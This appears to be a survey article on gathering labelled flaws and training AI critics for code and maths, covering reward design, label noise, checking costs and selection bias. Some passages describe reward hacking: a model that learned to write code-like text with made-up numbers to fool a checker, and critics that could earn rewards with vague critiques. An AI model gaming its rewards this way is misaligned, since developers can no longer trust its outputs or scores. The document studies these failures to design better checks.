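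These results don't contradict OpenAI's. Yang and colleagues had a verdict for every segment and looked for one narrow kind of error, so nobody had to choose the better of two free-form critiques. Their success suggests that natural flaws can make good training material once labelled, at least for errors that a judge can check against a table.

### Learning from a teacher's critiques

A stronger model can also write complete critiques for a smaller one to imitate. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train critics that advise coding agents while they work. Two agents attempted 500 programming tasks, and every five steps Claude Opus 4.6 read the record so far and looked for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misunderstanding the problem. For each error, it gave the evidence and a way to recover. It then rated the agent as on track, in need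 of correction or in critical need of intervention, and added a sentence or two of guidance.

The errors occurred naturally, and the critiques added the explanations that raw failures lack. One agent's runs provided 4,532 training examples, and the other's provided about as many. The researchers discarded malformed critiques but kept critiques from both successful and failed runs, because an agent can fail despite good advice.

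The researchers did not check each critique for accuracy before training. In a later analysis of 132 critiques, another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, rated 67% of the teacher's critiques and 29% of the small critic's as both correct and specific. The small critic's critiques fell short mostly because their advice was too vague. To address this, the researchers added a second round of training. The critic wrote ten critiques of the same situation, Claude Opus picked the best and worst, and the researchers trained the critic to favor the better one. They used only pairs in which the better critique was correct and clear and the worse one was not.

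In one Django task, an agent kept running a command that inserted a method into a file, and each run added more copies. The trained critic pointed out the repetition and the unsuitable command, and told the agent to insert the method another way. The agent submitted a correct patch ten steps later.

The success rates of six agents on SWE-bench Verified rose by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points when each agent used the best of the trained critics for it. GPT-OSS-120B solved 20.4% of the tasks alone, 16.8% with an untrained 4-billion-parameter critic and 34.8% with the trained version of that critic. Training clearly helped, although the researchers tried two intervals between critiques for each combination of agent and critic and reported the better result.

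Higher success rates don't show that the critiques were accurate, because some of the improvement may have come from getting the agent to finish rather than from finding flaws in its work. Near the end of a run, the critic was also told to recommend submitting any useful work. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a solution in only 36.0% of its runs without a critic, compared with 83.4% with the critic that helped it most.

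### Rewards without a reference flaw

Reinforcement learning doesn't need written critiques if a program can reward something else. The table shows how four invented critiques of ChatGPT's function would score under different rewards. All four begin by calling the function flawed.

| Critique | Correct verdict | Correct failure type | Revision passes the tests | Matches the reference flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
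| "The last line turns the sorted list into a set, which loses the order." | Yes | Yes | Very likely | Yes |
| "It returns a wrong result for some inputs." | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No |
| "It crashes when both lists are empty." | Yes | No | Possibly | No |
| "Use `sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))` instead." | Yes | No | Very likely | No |

The third critique is false, since the function correctly returns an empty list, but a reward for the verdict gives it the same score as the first. Models in the same family can also differ in how well they judge code and how well they explain its faults. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether somebody had inserted a bug into a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, their critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

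In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained critics to pick the correct program from a list. They sampled solutions to competition problems, ran the tests, and made lists of two to five programs, with exactly one that passed every test. The critic earned a reward of 1 for identifying that program and 0 otherwise. In the training lists, the wrong programs passed at most half of the tests.

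The largest critic, with 14 billion parameters, chose correctly 88.0% of the time on new problems with similar lists. Its accuracy fell to 66.8% when the wrong programs passed between 70% and 90% of the tests. Random guessing would give about 32%. A developer who wants a critic to catch subtle bugs should therefore include nearly correct programs in its training data, as Venkatkrishna and colleagues recommend.

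This reward doesn't check the critic's reasons. Because exactly one program is correct, the critic can also compare the programs and pick the most convincing one. That shortcut is rarely available in practice, since a reviewer usually sees one program and has to decide whether it contains a flaw.

*ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) rewards its critic for producing something closer to an explanation. (The similarly named *EXECCRITIC* is an unrelated system for agents that write tests.) It trains a coding model and a critic together on the same programs. The critic learns to predict whether each program will pass and to score passing programs at least 0.2 higher than failing ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. For failed programs, it also learns to name the type of failure, such as a timeout, an import error or a wrong output. The test software supplies the pass or fail results and the failure types.

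The critic's F1 score for naming the failure type was 64.6%, compared with 38.2% for an untrained critic. Removing this part of the training lowered the coding model's average success rate on six benchmarks from 48.3% to 46.7%. Even a rough reason for the failure seems to help, but "wrong output" describes thousands of different bugs, so a critic can name the type correctly without knowing which line is at fault.

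The other approach is to have a generator revise its output after reading the critique, and to reward the critic if the revision passes the tests. This measures whether the critique was useful, but the result depends partly on the generator. A strong generator may repair the code despite a useless critique, while a weak one may fail with an excellent critique. The developer can correct for this by also collecting revisions made without a critique:

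reward = pass rate with the critique − pass rate without it

If 70% of revisions pass with the critique and 30% pass without it, the critic's reward is the difference, 0.4. This formula still rewards the fourth critique in the table, which contains new code but no explanation of what was wrong with the old code.

Rewarding a critic for passing revisions could train it to solve the task itself, which would defeat the purpose if people are supposed to learn from the critique what was wrong. Gandhi and colleagues did not use this reward, but the agent they studied still copied code from their teacher model, Claude Opus. The agent, Qwen3-32B, solved 40.6% of the SWE-bench tasks when Claude Opus could suggest specific code and 26.8% when it could give only general guidance. But in 23 of the 50 tasks they examined, the agent given specific suggestions had copied more than 30% of the lines in its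 final patch from Claude Opus, compared with one task under general guidance.

The reward also doesn't discourage false alarms about sound code. If the generator ignores a mistaken critique, its revision still passes and the critic is rewarded. Subtracting the pass rate achieved without a critique removes that reward, but it penalises the critic only if the generator breaks the code. A separate penalty for reporting flaws in sound outputs would address false alarms more directly.

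### How many sound outputs to include

A critic trained only on flawed outputs can learn to object to everything, so it also needs sound outputs to learn when to report nothing. Gandhi and colleagues told their teacher to assume the agent was on track unless there was clear evidence of a problem, because unnecessary advice can make an agent doubt correct work and go in circles. The teacher's "on track" ratings then served as examples of sound work.

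The sound outputs should come from the same tasks as the flawed ones where possible. If most flawed programs come from hard problems and most sound ones from easy problems, the critic can score well by judging how hard the problem looks. Showing the critic both a passing and a failing solution to the same problem removes this clue. *Aletheia* does this in its lists, and *ExecuCritic* also compares passing and failing programs for the same problem.

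None of these studies tested different ratios of flawed to sound outputs while keeping everything else the same. Yang and colleagues used a balanced set for imitation, which gives a critic plenty of practice at both verdicts but differs from most real use. A critic trained on equal numbers may expect half of all outputs to be flawed. If it gives a probability with its verdict, a developer can correct for this using odds, the chance that an output is flawed divided by the chance that it is sound:

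corrected odds = critic's odds × (odds of a flaw in use / odds of a flaw in training)

Suppose the critic assigns a program a 60% probability of being flawed, or odds of 1.5. Half the programs in training were flawed, for odds of 1, but one in five is flawed in use, for odds of 0.25. The corrected odds are 1.5 × 0.25 / 1 = 0.375, or a probability of 27%. This assumes that the critic's probabilities were accurate for the training mix and that the flaws in use resemble those in training.

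A critic that only writes comments produces no such probability to adjust, so it makes more sense to include sound outputs at close to their real share, at least in the last stage of training, and then measure how often the critic raises false alarms.

### Keeping one problem's outputs together

A developer has to set some examples aside to test the critic, and should put all outputs for one problem in either the training set or the test set. Suppose the developer has eight solutions to each problem and randomly assigns 80% of all solutions to training. The chance that a test solution has no other solution to the same problem in the training set is 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. The critic could then judge test solutions by remembering that the answer to the cosine problem is 152 and rejecting every other answer, without learning to find mistakes in reasoning.

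Splitting responses into segments makes it more likely that the same mistake appears in both the training and test sets. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B had to count the first places in a table with 20 rows. It missed a row, counted 16 instead of 17, and missed the same row each time it checked. Cutting the response at every "Wait" turns this mistake into several nearly identical examples. If some of them end up in the test set, the critic can recognise the mistake from training.

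Different problems can also be nearly the same. Cao and He compared the text of their training and test problems using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of text fragments two problems share by the number of distinct fragments across both. They removed close matches, using a threshold of 0.7, and functions with almost identical signatures. Such a filter will miss completely reworded problems.

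When code comes from large projects, splitting the training and test data by task may not separate them enough. Gandhi and colleagues used different tasks for training and testing, but both sets came from the same projects, so their critics could have learned habits specific to Django or SymPy. On SWE-bench Verified, the 8-billion-parameter critic improved two Qwen agents by 5.2 and 5.0 percentage points. In the detailed results for 300 tasks in other programming languages, it improved each agent by 2.0 points, or six tasks. Those 300 tasks were also harder for both agents, so familiarity with the projects may explain only part of the difference. Testing critics on projects left out of training would show more clearly how much that familiarity matters.

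## What does a correctly labelled flaw cost?

Developers usually run a cheap screen first, such as a set of tests or a model's verdict, and pay a person to check only the outputs it flags. The cost of each correctly labelled flaw depends on what both steps cost and how many real flaws they find.

Suppose a developer screens 1,000 outputs at 5 cents each, and checking a flagged output costs $20. The screen flags 80 of the 100 flawed outputs and 90 of the 900 sound ones. The developer pays $50 for screening and $3,400 for checking 170 outputs, and gets 80 confirmed flaws for about $43 each. Checking all 1,000 outputs would find 100 flaws for $200 each. In general:

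cost per confirmed flaw = (cost of screening an output + share flagged × cost of checking a flag) / (prevalence × recall of the screen)

In the example, this is (0.05 + 0.17 × 20) / (0.10 × 0.80). The formula assumes that the check confirms every real flaw and rejects every false alarm.

A correctly labelled flaw costs much more when flaws are rarer. The table shows what happens if only 10 of the 1,000 outputs are flawed and the screen works as before.

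| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged | 170 | 107 |
| Flags that are real | 47% | 7% |
| Cost per confirmed flaw with the screen | $43 | $274 |
| Cost per confirmed flaw when checking everything | $200 | $2,000 |

Almost all of the $274 is spent checking false alarms. If the screen flagged 5% of sound outputs instead of 10%, the cost would fall to $150. Raising the screen's recall to 100% would lower the cost only to $223. When screening is cheap, the cost per flaw is roughly the cost of a check divided by the screen's precision. That is why each serious flaw CriticGPT helped find took about four reviews.

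A better generator makes fewer mistakes, and the screen may also miss a larger share of them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of unreliable checkers, describes a model that judged answers without seeing a reference answer. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the generator got stronger. At 17% recall and 1% prevalence, a confirmed flaw in the example would cost about $1,200.

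Whether a flag is worth checking depends on what a flaw is worth. Trębacz and colleagues weigh this up for their code reviewer with the following formula:

value of a finding = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The same reasoning applies to training data. If 47% of flags mark real flaws and checking each flag costs $20, checking pays off when a correctly labelled flaw is worth more than about $43 to the developer. Skipping the check saves the $20 but lets false alarms into the training set as wrong labels, so the developer needs to know how much damage a wrong label does.

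### What wrong labels teach

Labelling a sound output as flawed teaches the critic to report problems that don't exist, and the reverse error teaches it to overlook real ones. A label can also correctly mark an output as flawed but give the wrong location or explanation for the flaw. The critic then learns the wrong reasons, and a programmer who follows its advice will change the wrong line.

Random mistakes make a critic less certain, but systematic ones can change its verdicts. Let a be the share of sound outputs labelled flawed, and b the share of flawed outputs labelled sound. If the mistakes are random, a critic that fits its labels perfectly will report:

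reported probability of a flaw = a + (1 − a − b) × true probability

With a = 10% and b = 20%, the critic reports 80% for a program that is certainly flawed and 10% for one that is certainly sound, so its scores still separate the two. But suppose the labels miss 70% of security flaws, because functional tests rarely expose them. The critic then reports only 30% for a program it identifies as insecure. If it comments only above 50%, it won't flag the flaw, even if all the other training labels are correct.

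Rollout labels show the effect of missed flaws. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* used them to label about a million steps in 128,000 maths solutions, counting a step as sound if any of eight rollouts succeeded. Compared with human labels on a separate test set, such labels were only 61% to 67% accurate, depending on the model that wrote the rollouts. The researchers had a small model find rollouts that had succeeded only by repairing a wrong step, and stopped counting them as successes. They then also let the critic adjust the labels during training. These are the results on ProcessBench, averaged over its four sets of problems:

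| Training labels | First wrong step found | Sound solutions recognised | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts alone | 20% | 71% | 30.4 |
| Without self-corrected rollouts | 35% | 72% | 44.3 |
| Also adjusted during training | 47% | 74% | 57.4 |

Removing the self-corrected rollouts made the critic much better at finding wrong steps and barely changed how often it recognised sound solutions, as one would expect if training on the old labels had made it overlook errors. The same change raised label accuracy on the test set only from 66.5% to 69.3%, so overall label accuracy is a poor guide to how much a critic will improve.

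Evidence about wrong reasons comes mostly from code review. Centellas-Claros (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, inspected a widely used dataset and found comments that teach little about the code they accompany. A hypothetical comment such as "same problem here" is useless without the earlier comment. Language models had trouble finding such comments, even with a list of the types to look for. Cleaning can still help. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) used a model to clean the largest public collection of review comments and reports that a model trained on the result wrote more accurate comments.

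### Critics trained on deliberately wrong labels

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) flipped a known share of the human step labels in PRM800K. A critic that only scored each step was very sensitive to the flipped labels. One that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict was less sensitive.

Step-by-step critics are more likely to reject a sound solution when it is long. Lee and colleagues judge a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so one false alarm is enough to reject it. Suppose a critic judges each sound step correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will accept a sound five-step solution 77% of the time, but a sound 20-step solution only 36% of the time. When labels are very noisy, Lee and colleagues recommend critics that judge the whole solution, although these don't show where the mistake is.

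*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained two small reward models on human preferences, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in up to half of the pairs. It measured the margin, the average score difference between preferred and rejected answers. The margin of the model with 86 million parameters halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, and that of the model with 2 billion halved when 33% were wrong.

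A developer could easily overlook this damage. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With half swapped, choosing the highest-scoring answer from up to 64 candidates was no better than choosing at random, as measured by a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the scores given by the model trained on swapped labels to the chosen answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

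Which labels are wrong also matters. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins almost destroyed the training signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This is a problem for developers because people are most likely to mislabel close cases. The models were small and trained on general preferences, so the exact thresholds may not apply to a large critic of code.

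### Reinforcement learning with unreliable checkers

Most recent experiments with known error rates train generators by reinforcement learning, using a checker that sometimes gives the wrong reward. The results should apply at least roughly to critics, which can learn the same way from rewards for their verdicts or critiques.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when this kind of training should fail. Suppose the checker accepts a share x of wrong outputs and rejects a share y of right ones. A right output earns the reward with probability 1 − y and a wrong one with probability x. The difference is:

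advantage of a right output = 1 − x − y

If the difference is positive, training still favours right outputs, but more slowly. At zero it favours neither right nor wrong outputs, and below zero it favours wrong ones. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks matched this prediction.

If a critic is rewarded when its verdict matches the label, every wrong label rewards the wrong verdict instead of the right one. Training then fails once half the labels are wrong. But the critic may also learn to judge different kinds of output differently. If 60% of the labels on tasks with vague descriptions are wrong, it can learn the wrong verdict on those tasks even if only 5% of all labels are wrong.

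Performance suffers well before the theoretical limit. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for all its solutions to a problem. With up to 20% of these groups reversed, the final score stayed within about one percentage point of the score from training without errors. The loss was about two points at 30% and substantially larger at 40% and above. Each setting had only a few runs, so the true losses could be larger.

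Reversing results for individual solutions did more harm than reversing whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual reversals and 0.891 with group reversals, compared with 0.900 without errors. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a correct reward could later offset a wrong one. A stored collection of flaws repeats the same wrong labels on every pass, which may make them more harmful than these figures suggest.

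The worst results come from errors that a model can learn to exploit. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums with decimals. Random errors mostly slowed the training. A checker that rejected correct answers in a certain format also mostly slowed it, because the model learned to avoid that format. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text followed by a made-up number. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly" instead, the model mostly kept reasoning properly and reached 64.3%.

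The checker's initial error rate doesn't predict such a collapse. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start, because the model learned to produce more of the ones it accepted.

One-sided errors are not always worse than random ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which weak unit tests raised the training reward but did not change accuracy on new problems. Wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. But accepting wrong outputs tends to be worse than rejecting right ones. In one comparison by Rad and colleagues, where the two error rates had the same sum, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0 when most were wrong rejections. It scored 20.8 without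 errors.

The difference is clearer when a critic selects among many outputs. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proves that accepting wrong outputs limits accuracy, however many candidates there are. If p is the share of right outputs and the critic accepts every right output and a share x of wrong ones, the limit is:

highest possible accuracy = p / (p + (1 − p) × x)

If a generator is right 30% of the time and a critic accepts 10% of wrong outputs, at most 81% of the accepted outputs will be right. A critic whose only error is rejecting some right outputs needs more candidates but has no such limit.

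When a critic writes its own critiques, the greatest danger is probably a judge that accepts vague ones. If "this may fail on unusual inputs" counts as a match for many different reference flaws, the critic can earn rewards by writing that sentence about every output. Wrong labels that follow a visible pattern are also dangerous. If most outputs containing the word "regex" are labelled with a flaw they don't have, the critic can learn to object to that word.

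### What the remedies cost

Keeping only the labels that two methods agree on removes many errors if the methods make different mistakes. Suppose each method gives the wrong verdict on 20% of outputs. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of outputs, and only 6% of the labels they agree on are wrong. The developer then has to label about 1,470 outputs with both methods to keep 1,000. If instead both methods are wrong on the same 12% of outputs, the filter keeps more labels (84%), but 14% of them are wrong.

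Language models used as judges often share errors in this way. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges' errors were even more strongly correlated on the examples where they agreed most, and that the whole panel was worth only about 2.5 independent judges there. Adding another similar model may therefore cost a lot and contribute little.

An agreement filter may also work no better than the stronger of its two methods alone. Zhang and colleagues trained one critic on their filtered maths solutions and another on all the judge's labels, and the two performed equally well. In that comparison, a developer could have skipped the rollouts and used only the judge.

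Agreement filters can also change the mix of examples. Lee and colleagues had a model write step-by-step critiques of solutions in 14 subjects and kept only those that matched the existing step labels. Long solutions have more steps where a critique can differ from a label, so the filter removed many of them. Critics trained on the remaining critiques did worst in subjects where the filter had changed the mix of solution lengths the most. Relabelling with a stronger model and loosening the filter both kept more critiques, but neither improved the critics.

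Adding a second reviewer raises the cost of each correct label. In the earlier example, 80 of the 170 flagged outputs were flawed. If the first reviewer confirms only 90% of the real flaws and also accepts 20% of the false alarms, the developer gets 72 correct labels and 18 wrong ones, at about $48 per correct label. If a second, equally reliable reviewer checks all 90 labels at $20 each, about 65 correct labels and four wrong ones remain. The share of wrong labels falls from 20% to 5%, but each correct label now costs about $81. The developer could instead have spent the additional $1,800 on collecting about 38 more correct labels at the original 20% error rate.

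This calculation assumes that the two reviewers make independent mistakes. Independent mistakes are scattered, and a critic tolerates scattered mistakes best, so buying more examples may be better than paying for a second reading. If both reviewers misread the same unclear instruction, the second reading won't correct the mistake. Brunello and colleagues had each reviewer check the other's half of the logical formulas. In 9.1% of FOLIO cases and 7% of MALLS cases, the reviewers disagreed about whether the original formula was correct, and they settled these disagreements by discussion. A developer could first pay for a second reading of a small sample to see whether such disagreements are common and what causes them.

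Rerunning tests takes little effort but corrects only random failures. Suppose 2% of sound programs fail because the computer happens to be slow. Among 900 sound and 100 flawed programs, this adds 18 false failures to 100 real ones. Rerunning the failed programs removes nearly all 18. But a test that requires a function name the task doesn't mention will reject the same sound program every time, so someone has to read the test.

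Discarding unclear cases removes more false flaws, but it can shrink the collection a lot. Even with corrected reference formulas, Gemma 4 31B appeared to fail on about 71 of the 275 FOLIO sentences. Dropping the 49 ambiguous sentences would remove about 32 of those apparent failures. In MALLS, dropping 51 of 100 sentences would remove 11 of 14 apparent failures. Some of the discarded failures are probably real errors, and a critic trained without ambiguous tasks won't learn how to handle them.

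It is often most efficient to recheck only the type of verdict where most errors occur. Checkers of maths answers err mainly by rejecting correct ones, and Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. A small model called TinyV rechecks only rejected answers. It raised the trained generator's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step about 6% slower. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) likewise uses a small model to review a rule-based checker's rejections. Rechecking rejections suits flaw collection particularly well, because a developer would otherwise label the rejected answers flawed.

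A developer can also correct for errors mathematically. If the labels of a small, carefully checked sample give the two error rates a and b, the earlier formula can be reversed:

true probability = (reported probability − a) / (1 − a − b)

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies a similar correction to rewards in reinforcement learning and tests it with five pairs of known error rates. The correction works only if mistakes are random within each group. Gupta and Joshi report that a related method failed when wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates, and that only rechecking the labels helped.

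Paying to make labels a few percentage points more accurate may not be worthwhile. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a filter that allowed for the judges' shared errors reduced the share of wrong labels by 4.4 percentage points compared with a majority vote. This made no measurable difference to the accuracy of a small generator trained on the filtered labels, whereas 20% or more wrong labels clearly weakened its training. Before paying for more checks, a developer should read a sample of the labels to check for patterns in the mistakes. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that had changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found it only by inspecting examples by hand, months after the release.

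The most useful check depends on where the flaws come from:

| Source | Main expense | Typical wrong label | Cheapest useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed hidden tests | Writing good tests, if none exist | Sound code marked flawed because the test requires something the task doesn't | Rerun the test, then compare what it requires with the task description |
| Wrong final answers | Finding the first wrong step | Error placed at the wrong step | Have a judge that knows the right answer locate the error, and check a sample by hand |
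| Expert review | Reviewers' time | Flawed output marked sound because the reviewer missed the flaw | Have a second expert read a sample without seeing the first one's marks |
| User feedback | Separating complaints about errors from other messages | Flawed output marked sound because nobody complained | Leave outputs without feedback unlabelled |
| Bug reports and fixes | Tracing each fix to the change that caused the bug | Wrong change blamed for the bug | Have a model check whether the earlier change introduced the bug |
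| Disagreement between samples | Generating extra samples and checking disputed ones | Correct minority answer marked flawed | Send disputed answers to a checker instead of taking a vote |

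## Which errors does each source miss?

Selection bias arises because every source detects some kinds of flaw more easily than others. The share of a collection that each kind makes up depends on how common it is and how likely the source is to detect it:

share of the collection = (real share × chance of detection) / (sum of real share × chance of detection over all kinds of flaw)

Suppose 20% of a generator's flaws are crashes, 50% are wrong outputs and 30% are unsafe code, such as a function that lets users read each other's files. A developer collects flaws with unit tests that detect 95% of the crashes, 60% of the wrong outputs and none of the unsafe code.

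| Kind of flaw | Real share | Chance of detection | Detected per 100 flaws | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 20% | 95% | 19 | 39% |
| Wrong output | 50% | 60% | 30 | 61% |
| Unsafe code | 30% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The tests find 49 of every 100 flaws. Crashes make up almost twice as large a share of the collection as they do of all flaws, and the collection contains no examples of unsafe code to train a critic on. Running the same tests on ten times as many programs would produce ten times as many examples in the same proportions.

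### The chance of detection for each source

Hidden tests almost never detect code that returns the right results but is insecure, slow or unreadable. They also miss wrong outputs on inputs that nobody thought to test, so even the wrong outputs that are collected are probably easier to find than the ones the tests miss.

A developer who looks for wrong final answers will find only the errors that change the answer. By Yang and colleagues' figures, Qwen3-8B's table-reading errors change the answer 86% of the time on TableBench but only 34% of the time on SciTab's true-or-false claims. A collection that combined the two would contain too many errors of the kind found in TableBench.

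Experts can detect many more kinds of flaw, but only in subjects they know and in outputs short enough to read carefully. User feedback includes only flaws that users notice and report. If users notice half of a certain kind of error and report a fifth of those, the feedback includes 10% of them. Bug reports and fixes leave out bugs that nobody has run into yet.

For disagreement between samples, the chance of detection depends on how often the generator repeats the error. If each of n independent samples contains the same error with probability q and is otherwise right, the samples disagree with probability:

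chance of disagreement = 1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ

With seven samples, an error that appears in half of a model's outputs causes a disagreement 98% of the time. An error that appears in 99% of outputs causes one only 7% of the time, and an error that appears in every output never causes one.

### Why a test set from the same source hides the gap

Developers often test a critic on a held-out part of the collection. Suppose the critic trained on the crashes and wrong outputs above finds 90% of crashes, 80% of wrong outputs and no unsafe code. Its recall is 84% on the held-out examples but 58% on all the generator's flaws. The developer would not see this gap in the test results, because the test set contains no unsafe code.

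Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their test of already identified issues. Those issues came from an earlier reviewer model's comments that people had confirmed, so issues that the model tended to overlook were unlikely to enter the test.

Testing on known flaws from a second source gives some idea of how much the choice of source matters, as it did with CRBugBench's bugs caught before and after merging. But somebody eventually found all of those bugs, so the test doesn't cover flaws that everyone missed.

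### Reading the same code eight times

When a check has a low but nonzero chance of detecting an error, a developer can improve the odds by repeating it. Dong tested this on his 110 defective solutions, which had passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. An AI auditor read each solution up to eight times, and he counted a solution as flagged if at least one reading reported a problem serious enough to block it. He also measured how often the auditors flagged 150 solutions that had passed all the tests.

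| Auditor | Readings | Defective solutions flagged | Correct solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1 | 10.7% | About 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Three model families together | 20 | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with an extra instruction | 8 | 60.9% | 36.7% |

The eighth reading still added 1.9 percentage points to recall, so further readings by GPT-5.6 Terra would probably find more. But the extra readings also produced more false alarms. If the rates in the table hold for all 910 of the generator's correct solutions, eight readings by GPT-5.6 Terra would flag about 33 defective solutions and 146 correct ones.

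Adding the other two model families would flag 20 more defective solutions and 182 more correct ones, so only about 10% of the additional flags would be right. Picking at random from the solutions not yet flagged would do nearly as well, since about 9% of those are defective. A developer who has to pay a person to check each flag would gain almost nothing from the extra models.

When Dong told GPT-5.6 Terra to look for what the visible tests did not cover, it found more defects than the three families together and flagged about the same share of correct code. This suggests that a developer who knows where a source misses errors can improve it by telling it to look there.

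Some flags on correct code may point to real flaws that the hidden tests miss. Dong ran a fresh set of eight readings, which flagged 20 of the 150 correct solutions, and then tried the flagged solutions on the inputs mentioned in the auditor's comments. Two behaved differently from the official solution on an input missing from the hidden tests. Nine matched the official solution, and the comments on the other nine gave no valid input to try.

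Rereading helps only if the readings differ. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Dong's software ran at a temperature of 0, gained just three percentage points of recall over eight readings because it nearly always gave the same verdict. Even many varied readings can miss a flaw if each is very unlikely to detect it. If each reading has a 5% chance of detecting a flaw, there is a 36% chance that 20 independent readings will all miss it. With 40 readings by six families, some with the extra instruction, the number of defects that no reading flagged fell from 57 to 32.

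### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

The overlap between two expert reviewers' findings gave a rough estimate of how many flaws both had missed. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology, where researchers use it to estimate the size of animal populations. It works for any two sources that examine the same outputs.

If the sources independently find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and m flaws appear in both sets, then:

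estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Dong's study of scientific data lets us try this where the true number of faults is known. He took samples of 120 rows from four tables of physical measurements and planted one fault in each of 140 samples. The seven kinds of fault included negative values in a column that can't be negative and two swapped columns. A program checked the samples using rules based on the tables' documentation, and an AI auditor read each sample four times.

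The program flagged 92 faulty samples and the auditor 65. Together they flagged 112, so they had 45 in common. The formula gives 92 × 65 / 45, or about 133, which is close to the true total of 140. Dong did not make this estimate, but it follows from his counts.

The result is partly luck. Both checkers missed all 20 samples in which some values of the target column (the quantity to be predicted) had been shuffled between rows. The other six kinds of fault, which at least one checker could detect, account for only 120 samples, so an estimate of 133 is too high for them. The checkers had different strengths, which reduced their overlap and raised the estimate. For example, the program found all the samples with duplicated rows and the auditor found none. This overestimate happened to offset most of the error from the shuffled values.

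False alarms also distort the estimate. The auditor flagged four samples that had no planted fault. A developer who counted those as real would use 69 instead of 65 and get an estimate of 141. This additional error moves the estimate even closer to 140 only by chance.

### When both sources miss the same flaws

The estimate can be badly wrong when both sources tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose the developer in the first example also collects user complaints. Users report 60% of crashes, 30% of wrong outputs and no unsafe code. Within each kind, they are equally likely to report a flaw whether or not the tests found it.

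| Kind of flaw | Real number | Found by tests | Reported by users | Found by both, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 20 | 19 | 12 | 11.4 |
| Wrong output | 50 | 30 | 15 | 9 |
| Unsafe code | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 49 | 27 | 20.4 |

The estimated total is 49 × 27 / 20.4, or about 65. The two sources together found about 56 flaws, so the developer would conclude that only 9 remain, when there are 44. The 30 cases of unsafe code account for most of the difference. The rest comes about because both sources find crashes more easily than wrong outputs, which makes their overlap too large.

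Estimating each kind of error separately removes the second problem. The formula then gives exactly 20 crashes and 50 wrong outputs. For unsafe code, it gives zero divided by zero, so there is no estimate.

Reviewers' working habits can have similar effects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation*, a study of capture-recapture in software inspection, explains that reviewers who collaborate find more defects in common, while reviewers who specialise find fewer in common. Collaboration therefore makes the estimate of total defects too low, and specialisation makes it too high.

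### Fifty years of trying this on software

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1972, when Harlan Mills proposed planting defects in a program before testing it. If testers find half of the planted defects, they have presumably found half of the real ones too. Other engineers objected that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones.

In a separate experiment, Dong's auditor flagged 90 of 92 programs with planted defects, but only 33 of 110 with natural ones. Mills's method assumes that an auditor finds both kinds at the same rate, here 98%, so it would estimate 34 natural defects instead of 110. The planted defects were in different programming problems from the natural ones, and that difference may explain some of the gap.

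Later researchers compared independent reviewers instead. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) used eight requirements documents, each inspected by six to eight professionals at NASA. Each document contained 15 to 29 known defects, which people had made while writing it. The researchers applied several versions of the method to every possible group of inspectors and compared the estimates with the known totals.

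The estimates were usually too low. Briand and colleagues considered none of the versions accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the best type of model had a median error between 5% and 16%. This type assumes that some defects are harder to find than others, as in the example with crashes and wrong outputs.

These results aren't encouraging for a developer with only two sources. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, argue that an inaccurate estimate can still be useful if it leads to the right decision. They simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects, in which the estimate served only to decide whether to inspect the document again. The best version for two inspectors was Chapman's, which corrects for small numbers:

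estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

It led to better decisions overall than never repeating an inspection, which was the usual practice.
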